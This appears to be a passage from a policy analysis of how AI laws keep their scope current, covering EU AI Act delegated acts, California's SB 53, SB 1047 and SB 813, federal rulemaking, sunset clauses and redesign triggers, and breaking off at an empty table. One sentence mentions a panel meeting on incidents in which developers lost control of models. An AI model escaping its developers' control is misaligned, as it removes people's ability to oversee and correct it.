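A law can set its scope by some mix of compute, test results and company size, but someone will have to adjust that mix when developers change how they build models. In the European Union, the European Commission can do this unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, while in California only the legislature can. A US federal agency could do it by regulation if Congress gave it the power. SB 813, a Californian bill, would have relied on private organisations to keep their own standards up to date.

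### The European Union's power to amend

The AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, change some parts of the law through delegated acts. These are binding measures that the Commission can adopt because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have authorised it in advance.

Under Article 51, the Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts to amend the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and to supplement benchmarks and indicators "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It could therefore raise or lower the threshold, or add a test score as another indicator. It is less clear that it could remove compute from the article altogether, because its power is to amend and supplement.

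The procedure is in Article 97, which appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Delegation of Power and Committee Procedure*:

1. The Commission consults experts chosen by each member state.
2. It adopts the act and notifies the Parliament and the Council at the same time.
3. They have three months to object, and either of them can extend this by another three.
4. If neither objects, the act takes effect. It can take effect earlier if both say they will not object.

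The Parliament and the Council can block an act but cannot rewrite it. Either can also withdraw the Commission's power at any time.

The European Commission's *Article 52* also lets the Commission deal with one model at a time. A company has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model has high-impact capabilities, or once it knows that the model will have them. The Commission can designate other models itself, using criteria in an annex that it can update by delegated act. A company can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Designating a model should be quicker than changing the threshold because the Parliament and the Council have no period to object.

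A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can prompt a designation. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may alert the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. An alert requires a simple majority of the panel, according to the recitals reprinted in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2025/454* (2025), so an expert who spots a dangerous small model has to persuade 30 colleagues. The AI Office then has two weeks to process a complete alert, according to Springlex (2025).

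The panel may need information from the company before it can make its case. A third of the members must support such a request, and the AI Office can refuse it.

### What the Commission has done so far

The threshold was unchanged in the European Commission's text of *Article 51* dated 27 July 2026. An internal Commission note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold as a priority but gave the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one.

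The panel also took almost 15 months to set up. The Commission adopted the rules for it in March 2025, invited applications that June and appointed the members on 1 June 2026. The panel's power to issue alerts began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90*. On 9 October it held a special meeting about self-improving AI systems and incidents in which developers lost control of models. The European Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, mentions no alert. It is unclear whether the Commission has designated any individual model.

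The EU has meanwhile amended the AI Act itself through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026 as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It bans AI systems made to produce sexual images of people without their consent, and postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* adds that the amendment made the AI Office solely responsible for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The amendment did not change Articles 51 and 52.

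The Omnibus also gave the Commission a new delegated power to limit some duties for high-risk AI where product safety law already provides equivalent protection. The Commission has to adopt the delegated acts by 2 August 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. EU lawmakers set no deadline for using the power that keeps the compute threshold up to date.

The whole amendment took about eight months, not much longer than the six months for which the Parliament and the Council can delay a delegated act. They had reason to hurry because the high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) reports that standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards companies needed.

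### California's yearly advice

California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definition each January, but only the Legislature can adopt them, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. The Legislature has no deadline for responding.

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* (Public.Law) limits the department's review to three definitions: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department does not have to review the definition of "critical safety incident", and that definition was the main reason OpenAI did not have to report the break-in at Hugging Face.

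The public could comment on the first report only until the end of May 2026, according to the California Department of Technology. The break-in happened in July, and Sam McCandlish's statement about the Claude models came about six months after the deadline, so nobody could discuss either in a formal comment. The department can still consider both because the law requires it to assess recent evidence.

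An earlier draft of SB 53 would have allowed faster changes. The July 2025 version let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation every year, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). If the Attorney General adopted no new definition, the threshold of 10²⁶ would stay in force. A new definition could include only well-resourced developers at the frontier, so the Legislature would have to pass another law to include smaller developers, even if the Attorney General decided that they might also create a substantial risk of catastrophe.

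By September legislators had removed this power "to address opposition concerns", according to a later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee did not say who objected to this power, or why. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it unless amended.

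Legislators could have given the Attorney General's power to another agency instead of removing it. That would have addressed the reasonable objection that the Attorney General, who also enforces SB 53, would have decided both which companies the law covered and which of them to sue.

SB 53 does give officials one updating power. The Office of Emergency Services can let developers meet the law's incident-reporting duties by following equivalent federal rules, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It must withdraw this permission if the federal rules no longer qualify. As in Europe, officials can act alone when the change spares companies from duplicate work.

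### SB 1047's compulsory updates

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to set new compute thresholds by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, with the approval of a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The board would have included people from the AI industry and the open-source community, academics, and experts on weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. The bill barred members from having a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

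The California Legislature told the agency to consider how much compute had gone into models that were reasonably likely to cause critical harm. SB 53's list of considerations includes no equivalent.

If the agency missed its deadline, the old threshold would have stayed in force until the agency issued a new one. This avoided a period with no definition, but companies just outside the law would have gained from any delay.

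SB 1047 would have limited the agency's freedom to change the definition, because it also required a model to have cost more than $100 million to train, and the agency could not change that figure. At the chip prices assumed earlier, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP, a newly trained model would still have needed about seven times that much compute to fall under the law.

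### Rules from a federal agency

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, so no federal agency yet has a threshold to update. If Congress gave one this job, the agency would normally follow the Administrative Procedure Act. It would publish a proposed rule, invite public comments, respond to the important ones and publish a final rule with its reasons. The final rule could usually take effect 30 days later, or 60 if it was a major rule. The White House also reviews significant rules, which can take up to 90 days at each stage. The act exempts military and foreign affairs functions, which helps explain how the Commerce Department could raise its limits on computer exports so quickly.

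Companies could then challenge the rule in court. Judges can strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or failed to explain its decision. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), they have also interpreted unclear statutes without deferring to the agency. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required agencies to have clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance.

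Congress can still delegate if it gives the agency an intelligible principle to follow. If Congress wrote "more than 10²⁶ FLOP" into the statute and gave the agency only a general power to implement it, the agency would be in the same position as the Federal Communications Commission, which could not change the definition of an autodialer. If Congress instead covered models "above a threshold that the agency sets by regulation" and listed the dangers the threshold should reflect, the agency could defend a new number much more easily.

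### Licensed private verifiers

In its original form, SB 813, a bill that Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in California in 2025, would have had the Attorney General license private organisations to certify AI models and applications. A developer with a certificate would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. Each organisation would have had its own plan for assessing risk, and the Attorney General could have revoked its licence if changes in the technology made its methods obsolete.

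A verifier could respond to a new training method much faster than a legislature. If distilled models became more dangerous, the verifier could add a test for them within weeks and certify only models that passed. Several verifiers could also try different tests, and the state could learn which ones worked.

But developers would choose and pay their verifier, so a strict one might lose customers to a lenient one. To notice this leniency, the Attorney General would need the same expertise that the state would need to write the tests itself. The scheme was also voluntary, so a developer who saw no value in a certificate could stay out, however dangerous its models were. Private verification can keep oversight methods up to date, but a law still has to define who must submit to it.

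### The same discovery under each arrangement

Suppose researchers show on 1 February 2027 that a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the European threshold, can give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. Suppose also that every arrangement described here is in force, including those that legislators rejected or never adopted.

| Arrangement | Shortest time the law allows | Realistic date |
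|---|---|---|
| EU, designating one model | No fixed wait | Summer 2027 |
| EU, lowering the threshold | Three months, or less if the Parliament and the Council both agree | February to August 2028 |
| California, SB 53 | About a month for an urgent bill; otherwise 1 January 2028 | January 2028 or January 2029 |
| California, SB 1047 | About three months | January 2028 |
| Federal agency | One or two months, plus time for comments | Late 2027 to 2034 |
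| Private verifiers | No fixed wait | Spring 2027, for developers who take part |

The realistic dates are rough estimates. For the European threshold, they include nine to twelve months for drafting and consultation, then three to six months for objections. The Commission could take far longer, as it did with its definition of nanomaterials.

In California, an ordinary bill usually takes effect on 1 January of the year after it passes. SB 53 took about nine months from introduction to signature. If legislators introduced a bill at once, a lower threshold could apply from January 2028. But the discovery would come a month after the department's first report was due, and if legislators waited for the next one, in January 2028, the change would probably not apply until January 2029. An urgent bill could take effect as soon as the governor signed it, but would need a two-thirds vote in both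 houses.

Under SB 1047, the agency would probably have changed the definition in its next yearly update. A change would have taken at least three months under California's normal procedure for regulations, which includes 45 days for comments and a legal review of up to 30 working days.

The range for a federal agency is wide because past cases vary widely. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took six months on one recent rule but about seven years on Part 53. A lawsuit could add a year or more.

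### Speed against control, certainty and influence

Legal waiting periods account for only a small part of most of these delays. The Commission could have proposed a new threshold at any time since August 2024, but it has had no deadline, and perhaps no agreement about whether to raise or lower the threshold. Shortening the three-month objection period would not have helped with either problem.

A power to change the definition quickly can also be used to make a mistaken change. Bertuzzi reported that dozens of models would soon pass the European threshold, which suggests that much of the pressure was to raise it. The Commission may have avoided a mistake by moving slowly. If it had raised the threshold to 10²⁶ in the spring of 2026, the EU's presumption would no longer have covered most of that year's Claude models.

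One argument for leaving the decision to a legislature is that the definition determines which companies face fines, and voters can remove legislators who get it wrong. This is a good argument for having legislators decide what the law is for and what companies must do, but a weaker one for having them set a threshold that depends on the efficiency of this year's algorithms, which few of them can judge. A legislature can also leave an outdated threshold in place without voting on it, so voters cannot tell who was responsible. The European veto is a reasonable compromise because officials do the technical work and elected politicians can block their changes.

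Companies need to know the rules before they commit money. A developer that plans a $14 million training run in March could reasonably object if a new threshold in June made the finished model subject to an expensive audit. A yearly update on a fixed date is easier to plan for than changes that officials could make at any time.

Lobbying affects all four arrangements. In California, industry groups helped stop the Attorney General from getting the power. With an agency, large companies can afford to answer every consultation and sue afterwards, while small developers and the public mostly cannot. Private verifiers depend on the companies for their income. A yearly decision gives lobbyists a chance to influence it every year, although companies that want to keep an outdated threshold benefit most when no decision is required.

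### Safeguards for a faster power

A legislature could let an agency move the threshold within a fixed range. For example, the agency could choose any number between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP, but could not change it by more than a factor of five in a year. In two yearly steps, it could lower a threshold of 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²⁴, which is low enough to include the model in the example. The agency could decide who was covered but not add new duties. These limits would reduce the harm from a bad decision and, in the United States, make the delegation easier to defend in court.

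The agency should also be able to add a second criterion, such as a test result, in case compute stops being a useful measure. The Commission can do this under Article 51. The legislature could keep the power to remove the compute criterion altogether.

The agency should publish its reasons for changing the definition in a form that outsiders can check. The most useful part would be a list of known models that the change would add or remove, with evidence about what each can do. If this list were required, gaps like those in the president's 2000 case for raising the computer export limit would be obvious before the decision took effect. The agency could also publish a record of its meetings with companies and accept late comments when something important happens after a consultation closes.

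The law also has to settle what happens if the agency does nothing. Keeping the old definition, as SB 1047 would have done, is predictable but makes delay easy. A stronger default would be for an expert body's recommendation to take effect automatically. In California, the Department of Technology's January recommendation could become binding on 1 July if it fell within the permitted range, unless the Legislature passed a law to reject it. Legislators would keep the final say but would have to use it openly. A poor recommendation might take effect because nobody was paying attention, which is another reason to limit the range.

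A new threshold could apply only to training runs that begin at least three months after the agency announces it, so that developers could plan. This would leave out dangerous models that already exist, including the one in the example, so the agency would need a separate power to designate those individually.

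## Do sunset clauses keep oversight current, or only make it fragile?

An agency with the power to update a definition may still leave it alone for years. A legislature can respond with a sunset clause, under which a law, power or body expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause only requires someone to assess the law by a certain date, and the law continues even if nobody does. The old nanomaterial definition, for example, stayed in force throughout the European Commission's overdue review.

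### Four things that can expire

The effect of a sunset clause depends on what it covers. It can cover as little as a single provision, such as the US Environmental Protection Agency's authority to charge chemical companies fees. If that authority lapsed, the agency would lose income but could still regulate chemicals. Bergeson (2026), in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*, reports that Congress renewed the authority that September as part of a stopgap funding law.

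When a power expires, the body that used it still exists but can no longer give certain orders. When a whole law expires, its definitions, duties and protections all end at once. When a body expires, its work stops unless someone takes over that work and the files.

Legislators can treat similar bodies differently. One Texas bill set a date for abolishing the state's criminal justice department unless legislators continued it, but gave the Texas Ethics Commission a review every 12 years and said it "is not abolished". An ethics regulator investigates politicians, which is an obvious reason not to let them close it by doing nothing. But a body without an end date can still be closed. Britain's government closed UKXIRA, its xenotransplantation regulator, which had no expiry rule.

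### The case for expiry

In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) defines temporary laws as those with a clause ending legal authority on a specified date, and notes that they make up a significant part of Congress's work. Their main attraction is that they force a decision. An ordinary law stays in force until a majority votes to change it, so those who benefit from it can preserve it by stalling, even when others think it is outdated. Stalling does not preserve a law past its end date.

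*The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* argues that a sunset clause shifts the burden of justifying a power to the executive, which wants to keep it. The executive usually knows the most about how it has used the power, and needing votes to renew it gives the executive a reason to share what it knows.

The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás (2015) applies this thinking to new technology. She argues that when regulators cannot make informed predictions about a product, they should consider temporary rules that they can test and review systematically. She also recommends experimental regulations, which try out a rule for a limited time and often on a limited group. Another option is a sunrise clause, which sets out a rule now but delays its start so that companies have time to adjust. Illinois's requirement for independent audits of large AI developers, which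 starts in 2028, works in much the same way.

In a 2015 post on the law blog Balkinization, Ranchordás argues that regulators should experiment in favour of innovation when they are unsure which rules are best, but not when they are unsure about risks to public health or safety. With frontier AI they are often unsure about both. A temporary compute threshold is a sensible experiment, because regulators are unsure how to measure. Making the authority to investigate a dangerous model temporary is harder to justify on these grounds, since the uncertainty there is about the danger itself.

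Kysar (2011) argues that sunset provisions do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. An expiry date can lead to a better-informed decision only if somebody collects evidence in the years before it and legislators read that evidence.

An expiry date might have helped with the autodialer definition. The Regulatory Review's *Reinvigorating Congressional Reauthorization* describes a proposal by law professors Jonathan Adler and Christopher Walker to make important statutes temporary, so that Congress has to revisit them instead of leaving agencies to stretch old laws to cover new problems. If the 1991 act on telephone marketing had expired every ten years, Congress would have had to revisit the definition in 2001 and 2011, well before the Supreme Court ruled on it. But if Congress had missed either date, the ban on prerecorded calls would have lapsed too, even though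 it still worked.

### Nearly fifty years of sunsets in Texas

Texas has put expiry dates on its agencies since 1977, usually 12 years apart. Its Sunset Advisory Commission has ten legislators, two members of the public and a permanent staff. The commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) describes a two-year review cycle. An agency first evaluates itself. The staff then publish their own report, and the commission holds hearings and votes on recommendations. Legislators then have about five months to pass a bill continuing the agency. If they don't, the agency has up to a year to wind down.

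The commission counts 603 reviews of agencies and programmes since 1977. They led to 42 abolitions and 54 mergers, so roughly five reviews in six ended with neither. Many of those still changed something, as legislators have passed 80% of the commission's proposed changes to the law since 2001.

The commission also claims $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue since 1985, or $17 for every dollar it has cost. These are its own estimates, and they can depend heavily on one item. For the 2025 round, it expects net savings of about $135 million over five years, nearly all from placing prisoners in rehabilitation programmes sooner. Abolishing the Texas Lottery Commission that year added nothing to the figure.

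The lottery case shows how to close a body without dropping its work. Reviewers found the Lottery Commission was often passive and struggling to adapt. The Legislature let it expire on 1 September 2025, but passed a separate law moving the lottery and charity bingo to the state's general licensing department. The lottery now expires in 2029 unless legislators renew it.

Regular review does not guarantee up-to-date law. In 2018–19, more than 40 years after the sunset process began, the commission found that Texas still regulated alcohol under laws largely unchanged since 1935. The Legislature then cut the number of licence and permit types from 75 to 36. The standard list of 16 review questions covers efficiency, complaints, cybersecurity and even an agency's own use of AI, but not whether the agency's legal definitions still fit what it regulates, so an AI law would need to add that question.

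Critics on the right say the process has drifted from its purpose. Because the Legislature must pass a bill to renew an agency, interest groups can attach their own demands to it. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, says this has helped special interests enlarge government, and wants to remove the "must pass" element. With an AI bill, the same pressure could instead weaken oversight if companies ask for exemptions as a condition of renewal.

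Studies of other states are no more favourable. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, found that in several states most of the agencies and statutes reviewed in recent years survived, often with changes. It sees the process mainly as a way for part-time legislatures to bargain with agencies that know more than they do. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* calls the record mixed. Early reviews probably eliminated a backlog of low-value agencies, but then agencies learned how to survive and the reviews became routine. Archbridge still supports the idea of sunset laws, but suggests putting expiry dates on individual regulations instead of on whole agencies.

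### How chemical security lapsed

In 2007 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began regulating security at plants whose chemicals terrorists might steal or blow up. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later ran the programme. Companies had to report their holdings of listed chemicals. The agency screened more than 40,000 sites and classed about 3,200 as high-risk. Each high-risk site had to write a security plan that met 18 standards, and inspectors could order it to fix any failings.

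The authority for all this was temporary. Congress had extended it four times with support from both parties, according to HSToday's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess*. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for another two years. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) reports that opposition in the Senate blocked a motion to consider the bill on 26 July, shortly before the summer recess. The authority expired on 28 July.

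Inspectors immediately lost their right to enter sites and enforce the standards. CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Authorization Inspections Fact Sheet* told companies that they no longer had to report their chemicals or follow their security plans, though it encouraged them to keep their security measures. Four months later the head of the programme, Kelly Murray, listed the losses. Inspectors had been visiting 160 sites a month and finding security gaps at more than a third of them, and the agency had been checking about 9,000 names a month against the government's list of suspected terrorists. Murray (2023), in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty*, estimated that at least 200 more sites had acquired dangerous chemicals since July, but the agency no longer had accurate information about where such chemicals were. ChemLock, a voluntary advice service, continued,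 but Murray said it was "in no way a replacement".

Murray was campaigning for renewal, so it is worth checking these claims against a later audit. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, agrees that the end of terrorist vetting is the most serious gap. Companies cannot do it themselves, because they have no access to the government's list. The programme had vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 who were on the list. If the agency had gone on checking 9,000 names a month for the 40 months to late November 2026, the same rate would have produced:

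13 ÷ 500,000 × 9,000 × 40 ≈ 9 matches

A match does not prove that anyone was planning an attack, and the rate of matches may have changed. GAO describes no attack resulting from the lapse. But vetting cost only about $500,000 a year, roughly a dollar for each person covered when it stopped.

The government has also lost knowledge that it cannot easily recover. GAO wanted to examine the old inspection records, but the agency no longer kept them readily accessible, and GAO judged them too unreliable to use. Staff working on chemical security fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later. Companies told GAO they no longer knew whom to call. One recalled that when an illegal campfire spread to its fence, its former contact had quickly brought together police, firefighters and the neighbouring railway company.

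The lapse contributed to those staff losses but doesn't fully explain them. In its proposed 2026 budget, the administration cited the programme's expiry as one reason to cut $40 million and 178 posts, as quoted by the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News (2026). But the 214 staff were still there 14 months after the authority ended, and MeriTalk reports that the agency's whole workforce fell by 28% during 2025, from about 3,300 to 2,389. The cut to chemical security was larger, at 76%, probably because a team without legal powers was easier to cut.

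More than three years later, Congress has not restored the authority. GAO recommended that the agency at least find a way for companies to have staff vetted voluntarily, and ask for new legislation if necessary, but DHS rejected the recommendation.

The rules expired even though almost the entire House wanted to renew them and nobody had shown that they were obsolete or that the plants were safe. Supporters of sunset clauses expect an approaching deadline to produce a decision on the merits, but this deadline passed before both chambers had made one. The burden of justification had shifted to the programme's supporters, who met it in the House but ran out of time in the other chamber.

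### Renewal without scrutiny

Before the chemical programme lapsed, members of Congress were also postponing the review that its sunset deadline was supposed to prompt. In the House debate, one member called the 2023 renewal a "date-change bill" and hoped that the committee would then start improving the programme (Congressional Record, 2023). The agency had been preparing a rule to strengthen the programme's physical and cybersecurity standards, and Murray's account implies that the lapse stopped this work too.

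A 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks has both problems. It protects companies from some lawsuits, including antitrust cases, when they warn each other or the government about threats. It expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since kept it going through short-term funding laws. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, will not allow a long renewal without an amendment to stop officials from pressuring social media companies over what people post. That dispute has little to do with whether companies should share information about cyberattacks.

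Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share such information, told Roll Call that existing members had not changed their behaviour much, though the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. He thought the law's definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but wanted Congress to add terms such as "distillation attacks", meaning distillation without the developer's permission. Each short extension keeps the old definitions in force, and the argument over renewal has distracted from updating them.

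Letting officials renew their own rules avoids deadlock in the legislature, but makes routine renewal even easier. A 2025 executive order told energy regulators to put conditional expiry dates on certain rules and allowed them to extend each rule by up to five years at a time. Chemical Facility Security News' *FERC Sends 'Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting' Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) chose 5 December 2026 for a batch of its rules. FERC sent the White House another rule a month before that date, and the post suggests it may extend some of them.

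### What expires in AI laws and bills

Several recent AI proposals contain expiry dates, but most apply to limits on state law or to companies' duties. Few apply to the technical definitions, which are likely to become outdated first.

| Law or bill | What expires | When |
|---|---|---|
| House proposal, 2025 | A ban on enforcing state AI laws | After ten years |
| Great American AI Act, 2026 draft | Limits on state laws about AI development | After three years |
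| Great American AI Act, 2026 draft | Large developers' transparency and audit duties | After three years |
| EU AI Act | The Commission's power to amend the compute threshold | After five years, unless it renews automatically |

The Senate removed the ten-year ban on state AI laws in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1, but Republican lawmakers were trying again by November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). AI has changed so much in the past two years that a ten-year limit on state law is only formally temporary.

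The Great American AI Act, released in June 2026, would block state and local laws aimed at AI development for three years after enactment, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. States could still regulate how people use AI, as eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* explains. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* adds that the sections on safety frameworks, incident reports and audits would also expire after three years.

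If Congress let both the federal duties and the limit on state law lapse, states would be free to regulate again. Laws such as SB 53 could probably apply again, provided the states had not repealed them. That gives companies a reason to support renewal, since they would prefer one national standard to several state ones. But Congress could also renew only the limit on state law. Large developers would then have no federal duty to publish a safety framework, and states could not impose one. Congress could prevent this by making the limit on state law last only as long as the federal duties do.

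Opponents doubt that the three-year limit makes the arrangement acceptable. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, told Roll Call (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) that the bill would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. States could not respond to new dangers from AI development for those three years, a long time in this field.

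The draft does better with the oversight body. It would establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in law, and Trahan's summary gives no end date for it. The draft authorises $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, so CAISI's funding would come up for discussion at about the same time as the developers' duties. If those duties lapsed, CAISI could still write voluntary standards and test models, but it would lose the audits it was meant to supervise, leaving it in much the same position as the chemical inspectors with ChemLock.

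In July, some of the same lawmakers introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill's audits and incident reports but mentions no expiry date, so it is unclear whether the three-year limits survived. In late September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) described Congress as unlikely to pass any major AI law before the midterm elections. If Congress struggles this much to pass a law once, it may also struggle to renew it every three years.

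Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, the Commission's power to amend the compute threshold renews by default. The power runs for five years from August 2024, and the Commission has to report on it nine months before the period ends. It then continues for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. This prevents an accidental lapse, but the threshold itself has no expiry date, so the Commission can keep the power indefinitely without using it.

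### Which parts should expire first

A legislature could set the definition to expire soon and leave the body's basic powers in place. The definition depends on how developers build models this year. The power to demand documents, inspect a company or receive an incident report will probably be useful however they build them. If the 2023 lapse had affected only the list of dangerous chemicals, inspectors could at least have kept access to the plants and their records while Congress argued about it.

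The review has to finish early enough to influence the vote. Someone other than the oversight body should conduct it, because the body is unlikely to recommend its own closure and may be attached to its methods. A legislature's audit office would be a reasonable choice if it could hire technical staff and see confidential company data. The oversight body could submit a self-evaluation first, as Texas agencies do.

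The hardest choice is what happens if a definition expires and nobody has replaced it. If the law is left with no definition, it covers no models, so any group able to block a vote can end oversight. Keeping the old definition rewards delay, just as it does when an agency misses an update. Switching to a very broad definition would lead companies to press for a better one, but it would also give supporters of broad regulation a reason to block the vote. The reviewer's proposal is a better fallback if it is kept within set limits, as with the automatic recommendation suggested for California, because neither side can be sure it would prefer the proposal to a compromise.

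Suppose a law takes effect on 1 January 2028 with a definition that lasts three years. The first five years could look like this:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2028 | The law starts; the body's powers have no expiry date |
| January 2029, then yearly | The oversight body adjusts the threshold within a range set by the legislature |
| October 2029 | The audit office starts reviewing the definition |
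| April 2030 | It publishes its findings and a proposed replacement |
| April to September 2030 | The legislature holds hearings and can adopt, change or reject the proposal |
| October 2030 | If the legislature has not voted, the audit office publishes its final text as the fallback |
| January 2031 | The old definition expires and the new one starts |
| January to June 2032 | The audit office reviews the developers' duties and the body itself |
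| December 2032 | Deadline for the legislature to respond; duties and powers continue unless it repeals them |

Suppose the audit office lists the 20 most capable models in early 2030 and finds that the compute threshold covers only six, because most developers have switched to a method that needs less training compute. It proposes adding a capability test, which would bring the total to 18, but the legislature fails to agree on anything. If the office's proposal takes effect by default, the law would cover 18 of the 20 models in January 2031. With only a review clause it would still cover six, and with a sunset clause and no fallback it would cover none.

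Companies would see the first version of the fallback text nine months before it applied, and the final version three months before. The second review has a weaker default because accidentally ending incident reporting would do more harm than keeping an unneeded duty for a few extra years. However, an unneeded duty could survive for a long time, as the Texan alcohol laws did.

Three years may also be too long to wait before reviewing the definition. If the new training method appeared in February 2028, the audit office would not start its review for another 20 months, and the yearly adjustments could change the threshold but not the choice of measure. The law would therefore also need to let such events trigger an early review.

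## What should trigger a redesign?

A legislature can supplement scheduled reviews with redesign triggers, which are events or measurements, specified in advance, that require the legislature or an oversight body to reconsider the rules. American air pollution and aviation safety law have used similar arrangements since the 1970s. California's SB 53 relies on a yearly report instead, but in 2026 the governor began a redesign because of a series of incidents.

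### Planned adaptation

In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) use the term "planned adaptation" for policies that have both an advance commitment to re-evaluate them from scratch and a systematic effort to gather new facts for that re-evaluation.

A study of 32 American initiatives for revising existing rules found that only five qualified. Six of the others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the study could not confirm that any agency had kept them. Some agencies changed rules without gathering evidence. The highway safety agency published studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no rule that had changed as a result.

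The fullest example is the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) air pollution programme. In 1977 Congress told the EPA to review its limits on certain common pollutants every five years. In each review, EPA scientists summarise the research on a pollutant, an outside committee checks the summary, and other officials decide whether to recommend a new limit. Congress also added money for research on airborne particles, and a ten-year programme studied the questions that the next reviews would have to answer.

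These reviews led the EPA to tighten some pollutant limits, relax others, and change what it measured. It first targeted visible black smoke by measuring the total amount of particles in the air. When studies linked illness most strongly to smaller particles, it switched to measuring those under 10 micrometres across, and later those under 2.5. An AI law would need the same kind of change if training compute stopped being a useful measure.

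McCray and colleagues cite estimates that clean air rules provide about three-quarters of the benefits of all American regulation, and that particle controls account for 90% of the clean air benefits. If so, particle controls provide about two-thirds of the total, though such estimates are very uncertain.

The EPA often missed the five-year deadline and began several reviews only after opponents sued and a court ordered it to. Regulators have understandable reasons to resist reviews. A rule is harder to enforce if everyone expects it to change, and reviewing old rules uses money an agency could spend on new ones. McCray and colleagues also suggest that companies may prefer a poor rule to a changing one, while campaigners may fear having to fight the same battle repeatedly. They found that planned adaptation always came from outside the agency, so a legislature that wants it for AI will probably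 have to require it.

### Signposts and triggers

People who plan adaptive policies distinguish signposts from triggers. A signpost is something officials keep watching because the policy depends on it, and a trigger is the value at which they must act. For a flood barrier, the signpost might be the river's height and the trigger four metres.

In American aviation, the trigger is an accident. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to investigate every civil air accident, so nobody has to decide whether a crash deserves an inquiry. It also studies near misses. The board cannot change the rules itself, but the authorities have adopted over 80% of its more than 10,000 recommendations on all forms of transport. It became independent in 1975, after cargo doors on some DC-10s failed in flight and critics accused the aviation regulator, among others, of resisting the board's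 advice. *Lessons of the Past* (Oye, 2016) lists air safety and the particle rules as exemplary cases, along with Dutch dikes and Japanese earthquake codes.

Triggers could help with what Singer and colleagues call the evidence dilemma, which is much like Collingridge's, because legislators decide in advance how much evidence should prompt a review.

### Automatic changes and compulsory reviews

An air accident compels an inquiry but does not itself change any rule. Other triggers impose a change directly. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes a shared measure of how well AI models predict text. Each AI company could adopt limits based partly on that measure and promise not to cross a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. No new decision would be needed to make a company stop when it reached the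 limit.

An automatic change makes sense when legislators know the right response beforehand, as when a formula adjusts a threshold as computing gets cheaper. It makes less sense when the trigger shows only that something is wrong. If the law turns out not to cover several of the best models, the remedy might be a lower compute threshold, a capability test or a rule about companies, and someone has to compare these options.

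A legislature could combine the two by letting a small, temporary change take effect automatically during a review. For example, after a serious incident involving a model the law doesn't cover, developers of similar models might have to report such incidents for six months. This would be a small burden, and the duty would lapse if the review found no need for it.

### Four triggers for AI

An AI law could include the following triggers. The numbers are illustrative, and a legislature would need to test them against past data.

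| Signpost | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|
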